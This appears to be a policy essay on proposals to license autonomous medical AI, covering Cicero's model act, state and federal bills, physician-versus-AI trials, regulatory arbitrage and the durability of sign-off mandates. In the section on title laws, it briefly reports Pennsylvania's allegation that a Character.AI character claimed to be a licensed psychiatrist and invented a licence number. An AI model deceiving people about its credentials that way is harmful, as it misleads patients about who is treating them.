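Patients could sue the company, which would need malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000. During the provisional period, the act caps damages for pain and suffering at an amount set by each state, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. It doesn't cap compensation for medical bills or lost wages. The act's example of insurance coverage, $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, is typical for a single doctor. If a company treated 500,000 patients a year and one in 100,000 suffered a $1 million injury, its claims would average $5 million a year. The act tells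 regulators to take the number of patients into account, so whether the insurance would cover those claims would depend on the amount they chose.

Companies must also keep a copy of every version of their system for two years, so that inspectors can replay a decision. The requirement exempts components that the company cannot access, and the act gives general-purpose language models as an example. If a medical chatbot runs on another firm's model, inspectors could therefore find the chatbot's instructions but not the model itself.

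Each company offering supervised or autonomous AI must name a licensed physician as medical director, who oversees safety procedures and the handling of difficult cases. Holding the post does not count as practising medicine on individual patients or by itself make the doctor liable for the AI's output. This is close to the reverse of a moral crumple zone, since the director has some authority and little of the blame. The requirement would also create very little work for doctors, since a hundred companies would need at most a hundred medical directors, in a country with more than a million licensed physicians.

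### The clause about doctors' incomes

Under the act's statement of purpose, oversight should protect public health "rather than the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Sign-off laws seldom mention the income they protect, but this bill explicitly rules out protecting it as a purpose of oversight. A company challenging a restrictive rule could cite the sentence in court as evidence that the legislature had not wanted to shield doctors from competition.

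The January version of the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026) said that nothing in it was meant to advance the interests of "any particular healthcare profession". The wording has since become more pointed, and the regulator has changed.

| | January version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Who regulates AI providers | An independent board of 11 | A state licensing official, with an advisory board of 9 |
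| Seats reserved for physicians | 1 | None, though the 4 clinicians could be physicians |
| Votes needed to restrict AI | 8 of 11 | 6 of 9 |

The institute also offers a version with no board. It posted version 2.1 on 25 September. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, says version 2.1 keeps the 90-day limit, the two-thirds vote, the cap on damages and the terms for medical directors. Bihorac points out that the cap, the two-thirds rule and the act's insurance mandates plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies.

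### Two bills that stalled

Idaho's version, House Bill 945, was introduced on 25 March 2026 and heard two days later. According to the Idaho House Business Committee's *Minutes* (2026), Tim Frost of Cicero Action, the institute's lobbying arm, presented the bill. Members asked about human oversight, hacking and whether the board would include technology experts, then voted to hold the bill in committee. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 945* (2026) lists no further action.

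Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, an analysis for the free-market Idaho Freedom Foundation, gave the bill a score of minus six because it would create a new board, new fees, fines of up to $10,000 and a new licence requirement for some AI services. Opponents of occupational licensing have little reason to welcome a new licence, even one that ends an older profession's monopoly. Supporters of the bill have to persuade them that the software is already illegal.

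The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026), proposed by the chair of the House appropriations committee, had the same 90-day limit and two-thirds vote. Lawmakers advanced it on 24 March, but it went no further. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that only Cicero's lobbyist spoke in favour. The Iowa Independent Physician Group wanted a trained human to remain as a safety check. The Iowa Legislature's *Lobbyist Declarations* show the Iowa Primary Care Association against the bill and the state's nurse practitioners and rural health clinics undecided. The bill was supposed to help rural clinics, so their hesitation suggests that Cicero had not yet built much local support.

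Both bills came late in the legislative session, when most new proposals fail, so their defeat is weak evidence of how a better-prepared campaign would do. Iowa did pass a law on medical chatbots in the same session. Starting in July 2027, it will forbid conversational AI from pretending to be a licensed health care provider, according to Iowa HHS, the state's health department.

The proposal may return through the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of mostly conservative state legislators and companies that circulates model bills. ALEC posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* that is nearly identical to Cicero's August text. The draft becomes official policy only if ALEC's members and board approve it.

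### Congress

The Healthy Technology Act, H.R. 238, would change federal law to count an AI system as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if a state has authorised it and the FDA has cleared or approved it. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025, two years after an earlier version failed.

The federal bill would remove the federal uncertainty about Utah's pilot. It would do less for some of the companies that Cicero wants to license, because one class of licence in the model act is for services that don't rely on FDA clearance, and those services would not meet the bill's second condition. Cicero, like Doctronic, treats AI as a professional service instead of a medical device, but the FDA and the courts don't have to accept that description.

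H.R. 238 has not left committee, and the PATIENT AI Act, a Senate proposal on AI in health care, is only a draft. Holland & Knight (2026) noted in May that Congress had yet to pass any significant law on the subject. Bergman, writing for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a third arrangement. Congress would create an office in the health department to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard, and developers' fees would fund it. One national agency with specialist staff would do the testing, rather than up to 50 state licensing offices as in Cicero's scheme.

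### What the American Medical Association would allow

In 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. On 13 October it published a framework for AI that takes over clinical functions, which was more permissive than the policy might suggest. According to Nonalgorithmic, the framework's guiding principle is that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines this as permission to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine".

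The AMA would approve one function at a time, such as renewing blood-pressure drugs. Cicero would license a company, whose permitted work could expand as its software proved able to do more. Under the AMA's approach, a physician would presumably remain responsible for the patient's overall care. The AMA's later brief on liability would hold developers, hospitals and doctors each responsible for what they can control.

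The distinction matters to doctors, but the AMA also concedes a good deal in its framework. If AI may perform a task once the evidence supports it, doctors can keep that task to themselves only until then. The AMA does not ask the law to reserve medicine for people regardless of what machines can do. It may have judged that it could not hold that position for long, or its members may want to hand over some of the work.

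Unions have been less accommodating. *Healthcare workers warn*, from the AFT, a teachers' union that also represents nurses and other health workers, reports that nurses and physicians say Cicero's act could let autonomous AI take over licensed clinicians' responsibilities and would weaken protections for patients. Nurses have particular reason to worry about a licence for routine care, because they provide much of it.

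### Bans on AI therapy and on borrowed titles

States have restricted AI most in mental health care, after reports that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating with clients as a therapist. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administration and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as analysing notes. Violators can be fined up to $10,000. Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, and Utah passed a milder law that regulates mental health chatbots.

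The Illinois law protects therapists from firms that sell AI therapy. It does much less about general chatbots, which many people already use to talk about their problems and whose makers don't call them therapists. As with legal advice, a law can ban selling a service under a profession's name while millions of people get something similar for free.

Therapists' groups want more protection. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists three sponsors of SB 903, a bill on AI in psychotherapy: the state's psychological association, its association of marriage and family therapists, and a group representing behavioural health providers. The board's staff recommended supporting the bill if legislators amended it.

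Other laws protect only titles. Oregon forbids anything that is not human from calling itself a nurse. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence. In 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters, under the state's existing medical licensing law. The state alleged that one character had told an investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and had made up a licence number. The company tells users that the characters are fictional.

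Title laws prevent deception but do not reserve any work for people. A company can comply with them by adding a notice that patients are talking to AI, and Cicero's act contains such a notice too. Texas took a middle course with SB 1188, which lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they tell the patient and, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*, personally review everything the AI produced before making a decision. This keeps a doctor involved in each case, but as in insurance, the doctor may approve the AI's output too hurriedly.

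### Shortages against accountability

Cicero's best argument is that the present system harms people. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects a shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. A 2025 survey of 15 large American cities by the recruitment firm AMN Healthcare found that new patients waited an average of 31 days for an appointment. The Cicero Institute's bill summary, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, adds that people are already using unsupervised consumer health apps. If an app gives them bad advice, they may have no insured company to sue. On this view, refusing to license AI leaves patients with these apps.

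The comparison with unregulated apps is fair, but it supports regulation in general, including the AMA's version. It doesn't explain why restrictions should need a two-thirds vote or why damages should be capped. The Cicero Institute's January 2026 memo, *Unleashing Clinical AI*, offers another explanation when it promises a path to reimbursement and legal certainty for investors. If insurers would pay a human for a necessary service, they could not refuse to pay solely because a licensed AI had provided it. This clause may be worth more to the companies than any other.

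Opponents' first argument is that a company is harder to hold accountable than a doctor. A medical board can demand an explanation from a doctor and end their career, while a company can pay a fine and continue under new management. Bihorac objects that under the act the software makes the decision and the law shields the only physician involved. That protection is limited, since the physician, a medical director, could probably still be sued for running the safety procedures carelessly. An injured patient might also do better suing an insured company than suing one doctor.

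The second argument concerns the regulator. A state licensing office would have about three months to judge a medical system that may change several times a year, and part of its income would come from the companies' fees. For single-pilot flights, manufacturers bore the burden of proof. Cicero's act splits that burden between the company, which has to prove its case to get a full licence, and the state, which has to prove its own to impose a restriction. In between, the act presumes that AI services are allowed unless someone identifies "a specific, data-backed safety risk". For a new kind of system, data on rare harms may not exist until people have been harmed.

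### Trials of AI against physicians

The case for autonomy also depends on whether AI is as good as a doctor, and the evidence has improved quickly.

| Test | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 159 simulated consultations by text chat, with actors as patients (Google, 2025) | Better on 30 of 32 measures, according to specialists | 20 primary care physicians |
| 304 difficult published cases, in which the doctor or AI ordered tests step by step (Microsoft, 2025) | About 80 percent correct | About 20 percent correct |
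| 461 virtual visits by real patients (Cedars-Sinai and K Health, 2025) | 77 percent of recommendations optimal | 67 percent optimal |
| 76 real emergency patients, judged from their records on arrival (Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess, 2026) | 67 percent exactly or nearly correct | 55 and 50 percent for two physicians |

Each study had a weakness that favoured the AI. The physicians in Google's trial had to consult by text, which is not how they normally work. Microsoft's doctors could not search the internet or ask a colleague, and their cases came from medical journals, which had published them because they were unusual. K Health, which makes the AI in the Cedars-Sinai study, took part in that research, which reviewed past visits. In the emergency study, the doctors and the AI had only the written record, so the doctors could not see the patient. Even so, the AI did better in four different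 settings, so it is hard to attribute its whole advantage to the design of the tests.

These studies mainly measured diagnosis and advice, whereas a licence would cover treatment. One study came closer to practice: in its first prospective test, Google's system interviewed 100 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases, and the safety supervisor never had to stop a conversation. With only 100 patients, though, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3 percent. Blinded reviewers rated the system's diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cheaper.

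Patients' own use of AI is a separate problem. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 British adults invented medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full descriptions, the language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, and did no better than people using whatever they normally would. Those using the models left out important details or misread the answers. The models dated from 2024, and a system that asks its own questions, as Doctronic's does, may avoid some of these errors. The study is still the most direct evidence against assuming that an AI which passes a test will perform as well when untrained people use it.

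The best trial with real outcomes tested AI together with doctors. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to a process in which AI sorted the scans and sent most to only one radiologist. The AI process found 29 percent more cancers without more false alarms and cut readings by 44 percent. Results published in January 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 in the standard group.

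MASAI supports having one radiologist instead of two read most scans. It doesn't support removing radiologists entirely, because a radiologist still read every scan. But it shows how demand for a profession can fall a long way without a change in the law like Cicero's bill.

No published trial has yet tested AI that diagnoses and treats patients over time with no clinician involved, which the act's highest licence would permit. Such a trial is feasible, though. Suppose doctors' mistakes seriously harm one patient in 1,000 consultations. By the rule used earlier for flights, 3,000 AI consultations without serious harm would show with 95 percent confidence that the AI was no worse. An AI that made a few mistakes would need more, perhaps tens of thousands. A popular service could reach that number in months, provided someone independent followed up with the patients. Airlines would need about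 15 million flights because plane crashes are so much rarer than medical harm, so doctors cannot expect the burden of proof to protect them for as long as it protects the second pilot.

### Who pays for the campaigns

Lonsdale, the institute's founder, also runs 8VC, a venture capital firm that invests in health care technology, so he could profit from the policies the institute promotes. American policy institutes generally don't have to publish their donors' names, which makes it hard to tell who else funds the institute. ALEC gets much of its money from companies and foundations.

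The professions have money too. The AMA has spent roughly $20 million a year or more on federal lobbying, though only a small part of that can have been about AI. State medical societies, nurses' unions and therapists' associations lobby legislatures directly, and they have members in every legislator's district. In Iowa and Idaho, these groups faced a single outside organisation.

Doctors have the stronger position in state capitols for now, partly because AI providers don't yet have licences to protect. That could change once states begin to issue them. Each licensed company would have a reason to defend the new law, and it would also have a regulator that deals only with its industry and patients who would miss the service. Nonalgorithmic reports that lobbyists were already organising campaigns in several states for the 2027 sessions.

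## Moving the work to another jurisdiction

A company that can't get its bill through one legislature can move the work to a state or country with looser rules and still serve customers elsewhere, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. Shipowners have done this for about a century to avoid their home countries' crewing rules. American hospitals could have sent scans to cheaper doctors abroad, but few did, largely because American rules controlled who could sign the final report and who would be paid for it.

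### Ships and their flags

A merchant ship takes its nationality from the country that registers it, known as the flag state. At sea, that country's law governs the crew's qualifications, hours and terms of employment. Some flag states require owners or crews to be citizens, while open registries accept almost anyone. According to Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, open registries attract owners with low fees, little or no tax, lenient enforcement and the freedom to hire low-wage crews.

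At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 45 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body. The ten largest open registries held 55 percent the year before, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025) from ISL, a German shipping institute. European owners controlled 36 percent of the fleet, but only 16 percent flew a European flag. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, but ISL counted only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

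International rules limit how far a flag state can relax its rules for crews. The safety convention, SOLAS, requires it to give each ship a document that sets the smallest safe crew, though the flag state chooses the number. The training convention, STCW, sets standards for seafarers' certificates and requires at least ten hours' rest a day. The Maritime Labour Convention guarantees written contracts, monthly pay and a paid journey home. Inspectors in port can detain a ship that falls short, whatever its flag.

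None of these conventions reserves a job for any nationality or fixes a binding wage. A ship must carry qualified officers, but a Filipino officer's certificate can satisfy the rule as well as a Norwegian's. So ships still had to carry trained people, but the rule no longer protected the people who had held the jobs. *What Are These Countries Doing Here?*, an article on shipping in the Arctic, describes mass unemployment among unionised seafarers from the traditional maritime nations. *NATO Member States' National Merchant Fleet and Seafarers* (2025), a report by the seafarers' union Nautilus International, finds that NATO countries have fewer qualified seafarers of their own and fewer ships under their own flags. Larger ships and automation also cut crews, so open registries do not explain the whole decline.

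High-wage countries then loosened their own rules. Norway (1987), Denmark (1988) and Germany (1989) opened second registers, which let owners keep the national flag while hiring foreign crews at lower wages. The Danish one is now among Europe's three largest registers, so a European flag is often a poor guide to where a ship's crew comes from.

Countries have protected seafarers' pay better where they control access to the route. The Jones Act of 1920 requires ships carrying cargo between American ports to be American-built and American-owned, with mostly American crews. It preserves jobs on fewer than 100 large ocean-going ships. In March 2022 P&O Ferries dismissed nearly 800 seafarers in Britain without notice and replaced them with agency workers on an average of about £5.50 an hour, below the British minimum wage. The company could pay so little because the ferries had foreign flags and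 sailed international routes. Parliament responded with a 2023 law requiring operators whose ships call at British ports at least 120 times a year to pay the equivalent of the minimum wage in British waters. Operators that don't comply face surcharges and eventually lose access to the ports.

### American scans and Indian radiologists

Once hospitals could send scans over the internet, many people expected radiology work to move abroad, as shipping had. An Indian radiologist earned less than $35,000 a year, about an eighth of what an American one earned. For *Offshoring Radiology Services to India* (2006), Levy and Yu interviewed radiologists in both countries, spent several weeks at Indian firms, and found about 15 Indian radiologists reading American scans. Health Imaging's *Researchers* describes a similar search by Levy and two colleagues that found only one Indian company doing the work,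 with three radiologists. At the pace of a full-time American radiologist, 15 people would read about 195,000 cases a year, while Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, alone covered 150 million scanning procedures in 2003.

Most of the trade was in preliminary readings. A small hospital may take only half a dozen urgent scans a night, too few to justify a night-shift radiologist. It sends them to a "nighthawk" company, whose radiologist reports immediately so that emergency doctors can begin treatment. The next morning, a radiologist from the hospital's own practice reads the scans again and signs the final report. By 2005, about 1,000 American hospitals, a fifth of the total, were buying these services. Most of the radiologists who did this work abroad were Americans living there.

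To read American scans legally, a radiologist needed an American residency, American board certification, a licence in the state where the scan was taken and permission from that hospital. Insurers would not provide malpractice cover without these. One Indian firm offered fully trained Indian radiologists as "virtual residents", reasoning that trainees in American teaching hospitals also read scans before they are certified. It ran a pilot for several months but could not get malpractice insurance. The firm then turned to building three-dimensional images from scans, work that technicians do in the United States, and won a hospital's night and weekend work after a seven-month unpaid trial.

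Medicare's payment rules applied even to American doctors working abroad. CMS's *Services Not Provided Within United States* (2007), an instruction from the federal agency that runs Medicare, bars payment for any part of a service subcontracted to a provider outside the country. Its example is a radiologist in India who reads an American patient's scan. Diagnostic Imaging's *CMS makes it specific* reports that NightHawk, the dominant American company, had offices in Sydney and Zurich but was buying firms with radiologists in the United States, including one firm for $53 million. The 2007 text clarified an older ban that had kept offshore volume small from the start, so it did not cause a sudden fall.

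Sending American scans to India faced obstacles besides the law. India had about 5,500 radiologists, at least a third of them with a lower-level diploma, and its own hospitals were short of them. The savings were also limited, because the radiologist received only 15 to 20 percent of what Medicare paid for a CT or MRI scan. Britain had looser rules and let any radiologist on its specialist register read scans. But when a company with a £95 million health service contract used Belgian radiologists, differences in terminology caused misunderstandings. Singapore sent ordinary X-rays to India and cut the wait for results from two weeks to the same day. Levy and Yu found no evidence that radiologists had lost work in the United States, Britain or Singapore.

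A signature at home can hide work done abroad. The Radiology Group, an Atlanta company, had contractors in India draft reports, which its American radiologists were supposed to check against the scans. In 2024 the company and its chief executive paid $3.1 million to settle a fraud case and admitted that they had failed to ensure meaningful reviews. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company*, one radiologist signed more than 100,000 reports and often approved CT drafts in under 30 seconds. That many reports would take nearly eight years at a normal pace, but only about 21 working weeks at 30 seconds each.

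A whistleblower started that case. The False Claims Act lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and share the money it recovers, so a government that pays for a service can learn about rubber-stamping in ways a licensing board can't. The law firm Reed Smith advises radiologists to read every image independently and write their own report. If Medicare held doctors to that standard, an AI-written draft would save them little time.

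Two of the obstacles to offshoring would not hold back AI. India could not train radiologists quickly, but a company can run as many copies of a program as it can pay for. Medicare's ban depends on where the work is done, and an AI company can rent servers in Virginia. The licence and the requirement that a qualified person do the reading would still be obstacles.

### A chatbot hosted abroad

American states generally treat medicine as practised where the patient is. A doctor in Ohio who treats a patient in Pennsylvania by video normally needs a Pennsylvania licence. Most states have joined a compact that speeds up applications, but doctors still need a licence from each state where they treat patients.

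In theory, the same rule covers a chatbot on a foreign server. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) explains that in many states a company can commit unauthorised practice just by using a medical title, claiming credentials or recommending treatment. In 2026 Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont banned AI therapy chatbots. Pennsylvania's medical board took action against Character.AI, but that is an American company. A foreign company with no staff or money in the United States can ignore a state's order.

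Governments can instead put pressure on the companies that connect a chatbot to its users. In January 2025 Italy's data protection regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company claimed that EU law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, though determined users could still reach the service. The order concerned privacy, but a government could use the same method to enforce a licensing law.

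Most governments probably won't go that far to stop free advice. They have more control over what a person can do with the advice. A foreign chatbot can recommend a blood-pressure drug, but an American pharmacy won't dispense it without a valid prescription. The chatbot can draft a lawsuit, but a court will accept the papers only from the person suing or a lawyer admitted there. It can design a tower, but the city will require a local engineer's seal.

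Europe has a weaker barrier for prescriptions. Under a 2011 EU directive, telemedicine counts as taking place in the provider's country, and pharmacies in other member states must generally honour the provider's prescriptions. DrEd, an online practice in London, used the directive to treat German patients when German doctors were not allowed to treat people they had never met. In 2016 Germany barred its pharmacies from filling prescriptions written without direct contact between doctor and patient. It dropped that rule in 2019, after the German medical profession relaxed its own ban on remote treatment.

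The directive covers only prescriptions issued by a member of a regulated health profession, so an EU country that let software prescribe probably couldn't force the others to accept the software's prescriptions. A company would do better to hire one doctor in the most lenient member state to sign everything the software proposes.

### Countries that want the business

Patients can also travel to a country with looser rules. In 2010 the Cayman Islands agreed to recognise Indian medical qualifications and limit some malpractice damages in order to attract a hospital founded by the Indian surgeon Devi Shetty. The hospital opened in 2014, a short flight from Florida, but few Americans came in its early years, partly because their insurers were slow to cover treatment there.

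Gulf states have money to spend on health care and rely heavily on foreign doctors, so they have reason to welcome AI companies. In April 2025 Synyi AI, a Shanghai company, began a pilot at a clinic in eastern Saudi Arabia. Patients describe their symptoms to an AI on a tablet, and it proposes a treatment if they have one of about 30 respiratory illnesses. The pilot has reduced doctors' work, but a human doctor still reviews and signs each treatment plan.

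A Gulf approval would not let an American pharmacy fill the AI's prescriptions, but a company that had treated 100,000 patients in Saudi Arabia could show regulators at home its safety data. Whether those regulators should trust the data would depend on who followed up with the patients.

### Sandbox reciprocity

Within the United States, permission may spread more easily. Under the Cicero Institute's model act, a company can use its licence from another state to enter the adopting state's sandbox if officials consider the two schemes substantially similar. The licensing director must grant a licence to companies with an unrestricted authorisation elsewhere, unless the other state's rules are materially less protective, the company is in disciplinary trouble, or it wants more autonomy than it already has. These companies skip most of the two-year trial period.

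If ten states passed the act, a company could apply first to the state with the fewest specialist staff. Once it had a full licence there, officials in the other nine would need a reason to refuse it. The sandbox clause does not exclude a company whose first provisional licence was issued automatically because officials missed their deadline. Such a company could become eligible in a second state before anyone in the first had finished reviewing its system, though it would still face limits on patient numbers and other sandbox conditions.

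Since 2019 Arizona has accepted many out-of-state occupational licences from people who move there, and more than 20 states have similar laws. Unlike a nurse who gives up full-time work in Ohio to move to Arizona, software can be used in every state at once.

Companies in the Utah pilots might not qualify, because Utah has not licensed their AI and another state would have no licence to recognise. The model act also does not require Medicare to pay for AI services, and it leaves the dispensing of medicines to people and businesses that state law already authorises.

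When federal law requires states to recognize each other's rules, one state can weaken limits in the others, as happened in banking. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states the interest rate that its home state allowed. South Dakota removed its interest rate limit in 1980, Citibank moved its credit card business there, and other states loosened their own limits to keep their banks. No such ruling applies to medicine, so a state that does not pass the Cicero act can still refuse recognition.

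### Federal pre-emption

Congress can end arbitrage between states by pre-empting (overriding) their laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?*, a law firm's review of state limits on medical AI, notes that Congress could still return to the idea. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

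Such a ban would most directly threaten laws written about AI, such as Illinois's restrictions on AI therapy. Ordinary licensing laws are harder to classify, because they reserved prescribing for people long before AI existed and the House text exempted general laws that treated comparable systems alike. Judges would have had to decide whether a rule that excludes all software qualified.

Federal law can also protect a profession. If Congress passed the Doctors Not AI Act, no state could offer insurers a looser rule on the denials the act covers. The FAA's crew rules already protect pilots this way, since an airline cannot get a one-pilot rule by moving to another state.

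### Which signatures can move

The signatures most likely to move to another jurisdiction are those a person can use without anyone's approval at home, so I expect doctors' signatures to move most easily and pilots' least easily.

| Profession, from most to least exposed | What can move | What holds the signature in place |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Advice, preliminary readings and, where states recognise each other's permits, prescribing | Pharmacies, insurers and the patient's own state |
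| Lawyers | Advice, research, drafting and disputes sent to arbitration | Courts, which decide who may appear before them |
| Engineers | Calculations and drawings | The city that issues the building permit |
| Pilots | The airline's registration and the crew's employment contracts | The country whose airspace and airports the aircraft uses |

Doctors come first because several states are already competing to host AI that does their work. The requirement for a doctor's signature would be much harder to bypass if pharmacies and insurers everywhere required the doctor to be licensed in the patient's state.

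Courts protect lawyers well, but the parties to a contract can agree to settle disputes through private arbitration in another country instead. They often need no locally licensed lawyer there, and more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce the results. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, with a human who reviews each decision. Building owners can't avoid local engineering rules this way, because a building in Denver needs a permit from Denver wherever its designers work.

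Airlines have tried something close to an open registry. Norwegian, a low-cost airline, set up an Irish subsidiary to fly to the United States, and American pilots' unions accused it of using a flag of convenience to hire cheaper crews through agencies in Asia. The American government approved the flights in December 2016. The airline could look for cheaper labour, but it still needed two pilots on each flight because both Irish and American rules required them.

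### Whether competition improves the rules

Defenders of arbitrage argue that many mandates survive because nobody can see what happens without them. When one state drops a rule and nothing goes wrong, people elsewhere learn that it was unnecessary. Remote notarization spread partly in this way, and Germany ended up allowing much of what DrEd had been doing from London. Rules that only protect incomes should be tested this way.

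Shipping provides evidence on both sides. Port inspectors track each flag's record, and ships under badly rated flags face more inspections and delays. Lloyd's List reported that while Panama was on the middling "Grey List" of the Paris MoU, a group of mostly European port authorities, it was removing tankers that evaded sanctions and setting age limits for ships. The Maritime Executive reports that Panama has since returned to the White List by screening registrations and inspecting ships more strictly, and lost about 5 percent of its tonnage during that period. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria. The shipowners' association that publishes the table has an interest in that result, but the number of large ships lost worldwide also fell from more than 200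 a year in the early 1990s to 27 in 2024.

Other ship registries compete by asking owners few questions, and some registrations are fraudulent. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes the International Maritime Organization's work on registration guidelines, which will not be binding.

Competition improved the parts of shipping that ports inspected. Ports such as Rotterdam did not turn ships away for paying their crews low wages, so pay fell towards the level of the lowest-wage countries that could supply trained crews. If insurers and pharmacies required proof of low error rates, states that license AI would have a reason to compete on them. Few buyers would check whether a human had made the decision, so competition would not help preserve the human signature.

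It also matters whether the people affected by a looser rule chose it. A patient who uses an AI doctor licensed in another state has at least agreed to it, though many patients can't judge its quality, while seafarers did not choose their ship's flag. The threat of leaving can also weaken workers before any work moves. Norway, Denmark and Germany created their second registers partly to keep ships that had not yet left. A medical society that asks a legislature for a strict AI rule may be told that the AI company will apply in another state instead.

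## Can a law protect people whose other sources of power have gone?

A medical society can resist a company's threat to move to another state if legislators need something from doctors, such as their work or their support in elections. Once software can do the work, the licensing law may be the doctors' main remaining source of power. The circularity objection is that such a law won't last, because keeping a law that others want to drop takes power.

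### The objection in six steps

Nobody seems to have published the whole objection as an argument about licensing laws, but several writers supply its parts. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets have served people fairly well largely because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect states that live off AI to neglect their citizens, as many oil states do. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why promises made under pressure often fail. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

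1. Governments and companies make concessions to people whose work, money or cooperation they need.
2. AI that does the work as well or better removes much of that need.
3. A concession won by a passing threat lapses when the threat passes, unless the concession itself gives the winners lasting power.
4. A sign-off mandate is a concession that a legislature can repeal and an agency can stop enforcing.
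5. The better AI becomes, the more other people gain by dropping or evading the mandate.
6. So the mandate will tend to fail just when its holders have nothing else to bargain with.

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to applying this to sign-off laws. They list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among possible remedies, but warn that the more value such rules sacrifice, the more reason companies have to get around them. They expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps".

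Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, sets out the reasoning about promises in a model. An elite rules, and the citizens can revolt. A revolt destroys a share *µ* of the economy, and the citizens divide what remains, so each of them gets

(1 − *µ*)*ȳ* / (1 − *δ*)

a year, where *ȳ* is average income and *δ* is the elite's share of the population. In any year there is a probability *q* that the citizens are organised enough to revolt at a bearable cost. In all other years *µ* equals 1, which means that a revolt would destroy everything, so the elite has nothing to fear.

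Suppose that a revolt would permanently destroy 40 percent of a country's income, the elite is a tenth of the population, and citizens normally earn half the average income. A revolt would give citizens two-thirds of the average every year. To prevent it, the elite offers to raise their income to 90 percent of the average, but it has a reason to pay only in years when the citizens are organised. If that is one year in ten, their income over time comes to about 54 percent of the average, and they would do better to revolt. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson propose solving this problem by giving citizens the vote. Voters can choose redistribution even in years when they are not organised, so it no longer depends on the elite's willingness to pay.

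The objection therefore depends on whether a sign-off mandate is more like a payment or a vote. Governments may prefer to offer payments. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* argues that the ruling elites of nineteenth-century Britain and Prussia used temporary trade concessions to delay extending the vote. A state that wants to calm its doctors could likewise offer a review rule that an agency can rewrite next year, instead of giving the medical board a binding vote.

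### What can hold a law in place

The claim that better AI removes the need for the signer is the most doubtful step, because the mandate itself creates that need. A pharmacy must have a prescriber's order no matter how good the software is, and the fees doctors earn from this requirement help them pay lobbyists.

Small groups are also good at defending such fees. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a few people with a lot at stake organise more easily than many people with a little at stake each. If a licensing rule brings a million doctors an extra $30,000 a year each, the $30 billion total costs 340 million Americans about $88 each. Many doctors will pay dues to protect that income, but few patients will write to a legislator about so small an amount.

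But under Olson's theory, AI companies have an even greater advantage, since they are fewer and each has more to gain. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

Concentrated groups sometimes lose their legal protection anyway. From 1935, American trucking companies needed a federal certificate for the routes they served, which kept out competitors. The truckers' association and the Teamsters union defended the system. In the late 1970s the agency that issued the certificates began granting them freely, and in 1980 Congress loosened the law. The economist Nancy Rose found that unionised truck drivers' pay advantage over other drivers then fell from about 50 percent to less than 30 percent. In *The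 Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk attribute such defeats largely to ideas. Economists had convinced leaders of both parties that the rules raised prices, at a time when inflation was the public's main worry. Supporters of AI prescribing can make a similar case about the cost of seeing a doctor.

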